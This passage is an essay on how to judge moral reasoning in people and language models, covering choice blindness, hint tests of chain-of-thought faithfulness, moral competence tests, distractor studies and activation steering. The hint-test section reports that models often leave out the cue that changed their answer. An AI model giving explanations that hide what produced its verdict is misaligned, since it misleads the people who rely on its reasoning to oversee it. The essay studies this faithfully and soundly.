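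This effect, called choice blindness, shows that a fluent and sincere justification need not come from the reasoning that led to the verdict. It doesn't show that participants had no reasons for their original ratings. They may have trusted the form more than their memory, then looked for the best argument for the position it seemed to record. A scorer who saw only the transcript could still have assigned that argument to a high stage.

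People can also follow a principle they cannot state. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked participants in an online study to judge pairs of cases that differed in one respect, and then to explain why they had judged them differently. Participants tended to follow three principles, but they could state some better than others.

| Principle | Approximate share of explanations that stated it |
|---|---|
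| Harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act | 80% |
| Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't | 60% |
| Harm used as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect | 30% |

Someone might think it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to stop it, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where the man is standing. These judgements follow a distinction that philosophers have defended for centuries, even if the person making them can't explain why the two cases differ.

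### Can reasons guide a judgement silently?

Rationalists, who think that reasoning plays a larger part in moral judgement than Haidt allows, reply that reasons can guide a judgement even if the person doesn't consciously go over them at the time. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking through the rules of the road can still correctly explain why she stopped. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom (2003) argue that earlier reasoning can shape later intuitions, and that people influence their intuitions by choosing what to attend to. Someone who became a vegetarian because of an argument about farming may later feel disgust at meat immediately, as a result of that earlier reasoning. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons (2007) argue that a person's settled habits of mind can embody a principle even if she never thinks of it while judging.

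Cushman's study supports part of this reply, because people's judgements followed the means principle although few could state it. It also supports Rest's doubts about relying on interviews. But the reply doesn't justify every explanation. Anyone could claim that a reason influenced their judgement without conscious thought, so the claim needs a test. If the driver stopped because the light was red, she would have kept going if it had been green. If someone says that Heinz may steal because his wife will die, we can ask whether he may still steal if she would recover without the drug.

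### The hint test for models

A model's chain of thought or explanation is faithful to the extent that it states what produced the answer. Researchers usually can't observe the cause directly, so they add a cue they know will change some answers and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

Suppose a model says that Heinz should steal the drug in 20 of 100 runs. When researchers add "A professor of ethics thinks he should steal it" to the prompt, the number rises to 70, so about 50 of those answers are due to the added sentence. If only 10 of the 70 mention the professor, at least 40 or so leave out what changed the verdict. The reasons they give may be about the value of life instead, and a judge could reasonably place them at Stage 5.

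Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length do better, but their reasoning is still not a full record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint on exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. However, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found the same year that models almost always wrote out their working when a hint was too complicated to use without it.

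Both results come from questions with correct answers. A model can answer in one word whether Heinz should steal the drug, so it probably doesn't need written steps to reach a verdict, which makes moral dilemmas more like the simple hints than the complicated ones. Explanations written after the choice are an even worse guide to how the model made it, and Samway and colleagues found that they lean further towards consequences than reasoning written beforehand.

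The hint test also has limits. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look again and find an argument that does settle the question, in which case failing to mention her is a smaller fault. A model can also mention a hint without having used it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning more directly, in a way that isn't possible with people, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes and letting the model continue. If a model has written that the druggist can wait for his money, researchers can change this to say that he can't. If the verdict and the rest of the argument stay the same however often they do this, the model was not relying on that sentence.

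A model's statements about its own uncertainty also need checking. According to Harvard's Ash Center, models in one study described tragic trade-offs as difficult but resolved them almost uniformly, while people in earlier research chose roughly at random between the two options. The researchers call this "shedding crocodile tears". The uniform choices do suggest that the models were not close to undecided. But a decision can also be difficult because either option means a serious loss. A parent who would always save the younger of two children would still find the choice difficult. As with the mismatches between stage and choice in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, researchers have to establish what a model's words imply before calling its choice inconsistent with them.

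### Moral performance and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a broader programme of tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, they distinguish producing morally appropriate answers (moral performance) from producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). They call the difficulty of telling competence from a good imitation the facsimile problem.

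They argue that competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, doesn't believe current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

The programme includes confirmatory tests and adversarial tests. The adversarial tests are designed to expose imitation by using new cases in which copying a familiar answer would be a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a man is both father and half-brother to a child conceived by artificial insemination. This could happen if a couple used sperm from the husband's father. The case sounds like incest, but the donor and the mother are not related and have not had sex. A model that condemns it as incest has probably reacted to the family relationships alone. A better answer might address whether everyone agreed freely,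 what the child will be told, and what part the grandfather will play.

A confirmatory test checks for positive evidence that a model responds to the right considerations. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no moral difference to the lie. A competent model should therefore change its judgement if the lie is for a surprise party, but not if only the day changes.

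Failing an adversarial test is more informative than passing one. Mistaking the sperm donation for incest reveals a specific weakness, but a model may get the case right because its training data included discussions of it, especially now that *Nature* has published it.

### Changing what matters and what doesn't

These tests work only if researchers make both kinds of change.

| Kind of reasoner | When a relevant fact changes | When an irrelevant fact changes |
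|---|---|---|
| Follows what matters | Judgement changes | Judgement stays the same |
| Repeats a template | Judgement stays the same | Judgement stays the same |
| Reacts to any new wording | Judgement changes | Judgement changes |

A test of moral reasoning needs both relevant and irrelevant changes to a scenario, because a reasoner that repeats a template can pass when only irrelevant details change, and one that reacts to everything can pass when only relevant details change. Most research hasn't systematically made either kind of change. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used prepared scenarios that already highlight the relevant features.

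*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests whether irrelevant material changes a model's moral judgements. Andrew Shaw and colleagues placed short stories or pictures with no bearing on the question before existing moral problems, then measured how the probability of each answer changed. The stories could be pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell).

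The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered its average probability of choosing the action that follows a moral rule by more than 30 percentage points. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it. Compared with neutral stories, the largest drop in any of the four models was a little over 10 points, so most of the 30-point drop came from adding any story, not from its mood. GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's behaviour. Pictures had much smaller effects, under 2 points.

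Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. One chain of thought suggests why. After a story about a messy roommate, Qwen3-4B wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and that this could influence the decision. The reasoning is faithful in that it openly mentions the distractor, but the model was predicting what someone in that mood would do instead of deciding what that person should do. A distractor that is irrelevant to the moral question can still be relevant to this prediction, so the instructions have to make clear which question the model should answer.

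In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with larger models. Their dataset, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 generated, covering concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty in settings from family life to public institutions. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers added one of Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history.

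The additions often changed how many features a model listed. To find out whether the content had also changed, the researchers converted each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, matched it with the most similar feature in the other list, and averaged the similarities. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored about that low under several conditions, so the measure can detect a complete failure.

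It could easily miss a smaller one. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean case. After the researchers add a distraction, nine of them have a match with a similarity of 0.9, but the tenth, that the children are being neglected, has disappeared and its closest match scores 0.5. The average is

(9 × 0.9 + 0.5)/10 = 0.86,

which equals the best result in the study although the model has lost the most important fact. Clearing the level for unrelated cases is also a low bar, since even a poor list for the same case should do that. A stricter standard would be the similarity between lists from two separate sets of runs on the same clean case.

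Kilov and colleagues' result is compatible with Shaw's, although they present it as contrary. Shaw mostly measured the verdicts of small models that had to answer immediately, while MORPH-1K measured the features listed by much stronger models reasoning at high effort. A model could list the same features every time and still weigh them differently after reading about a foul smell. Kilov and colleagues concede that a model producing a generic list for every case would look perfectly stable.

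Relevant changes could expose such a model. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote dilemmas in which an action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, they responded most to the stated benefits. In a survey of 132 people, the family version had the largest effect, at 12 points, and the stated benefits had the smallest, at 8.

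These shifts show that models don't simply repeat one verdict, but whether they show competence depends on a moral question. Many people think that a father may do more for his own child than for a stranger, while a strict utilitarian thinks the relationship should make no difference. Vivid suffering is even harder to classify, because the researchers tried to keep the facts the same and change only their prominence. Rewarding a model for responding to family assumes that family should matter. Changing whether the medicine works avoids this problem, because nearly everyone agrees that a medicine's effectiveness matters.

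The comparison with people is also limited. Sauter and Schirmer combined the participants into a single respondent, so their results don't show how any individual responds. They tested whether the scenarios that had the largest effect on people also had the largest effect on models. The survey had only 20 scenarios, so a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. Most of the correlations they report for the best-matched models are below that.

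### What measurements inside a model add

Researchers can also look for moral concepts inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If sentences about harm tend to produce different activations from neutral sentences, the difference between the two averages defines a direction for harm. Researchers can use this direction to detect when the model is processing text about harm. They can also add it to the activations, which is called steering, to test whether it affects what the model does.

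*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports both kinds of test in 14 models. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five types: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven models without post-training had a detectable direction for every type, although the weakest directions separated moral from neutral Reddit posts only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that models learn distinctions between moral concerns from predicting text, before anyone trains them to give acceptable answers. Post-training strengthened some of these directions and weakened others.

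The researchers then steered the models as they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of a direction steadily raised the ratings of matching statements, and subtracting it lowered them. The directions therefore causally affect answers. But the researchers selected the layer of each model that responded best, so the effect is probably weaker at a typical layer.

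In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared such directions with one another in three models without post-training, using the theory's later version, which adds liberty as a sixth concern. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions built the same way for non-moral concepts. There was no sign of the theory's division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that hold groups together. However, the test could not have reached statistical significance whatever the data showed, so we can conclude little about whether the division exists.

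The paper also says that models represent "moral tension itself". Its evidence is the directions for dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. The directions for the two concerns accounted for at most about a tenth of each dilemma's direction. The rest might represent conflict, but Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis suggests that much of it reflects style, because the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements. To separate conflict from style, researchers could compare the dilemmas with stories in the same style that raise only one moral concern.

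Organized representations do not show that a model reasons with them. Representing harm can help a model predict the next word of a story about a cruel father, even if that information never affects a verdict. Reblitz-Richardson studied the representations, not their effect on judgements. Steering a model towards care does make it rate care as more important, but this doesn't show that the same direction determines what the model says about Heinz without steering.

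Steering a model's judgement of cases comes closer to showing how the judgement was reached. Sauter and Schirmer report that they could reliably raise or lower how much a model's choices responded to changes in context. A more direct test would remove a direction from the model's activations instead of adding one. Suppose a model's answer is that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife will suffer. Researchers could remove the direction for care and repeat the question. If the stated reason produced the verdict, the model's support for the theft should fall, while its answers about a broken contract or arithmetic should stay about the same. If its verdict and explanation do not change, either the direction did not produce the verdict or the model has another way to reach it.

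### Two claims that need different evidence

A score for moral reasoning directly supports only claims about the text, such as that it appeals to a principle. We need further evidence to make claims about the process behind the text, such as that the principle led to the verdict.

| Claim | Evidence needed from people | Evidence needed from models |
|---|---|---|
| The justification has a certain structure | Answers they wrote themselves, and scorers who agree and don't know who wrote them | The same scoring, over repeated runs of a named version |
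| The stated reasons produced the judgement | Judgements of new cases that change when the reason no longer applies and stay the same when only irrelevant details change | The same changes, plus hints, edits to the chain of thought and removal of internal directions |

Evidence about how a judgement was reached is a matter of degree, because a judgement can have several causes. A person may have judged partly from a principle and partly from disgust, and a model's verdict may depend on both the wife's life and the professor's opinion.

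Whether stated reasons need to show how a judgement was reached depends on what the reasoning is for. A hospital ethics committee that asks a chatbot for considerations it may have missed can judge the list on its merits, however the chatbot produced it. If the hospital lets the chatbot decide which patient gets a kidney, it needs to know that the stated reasons are the ones that will decide the next case.
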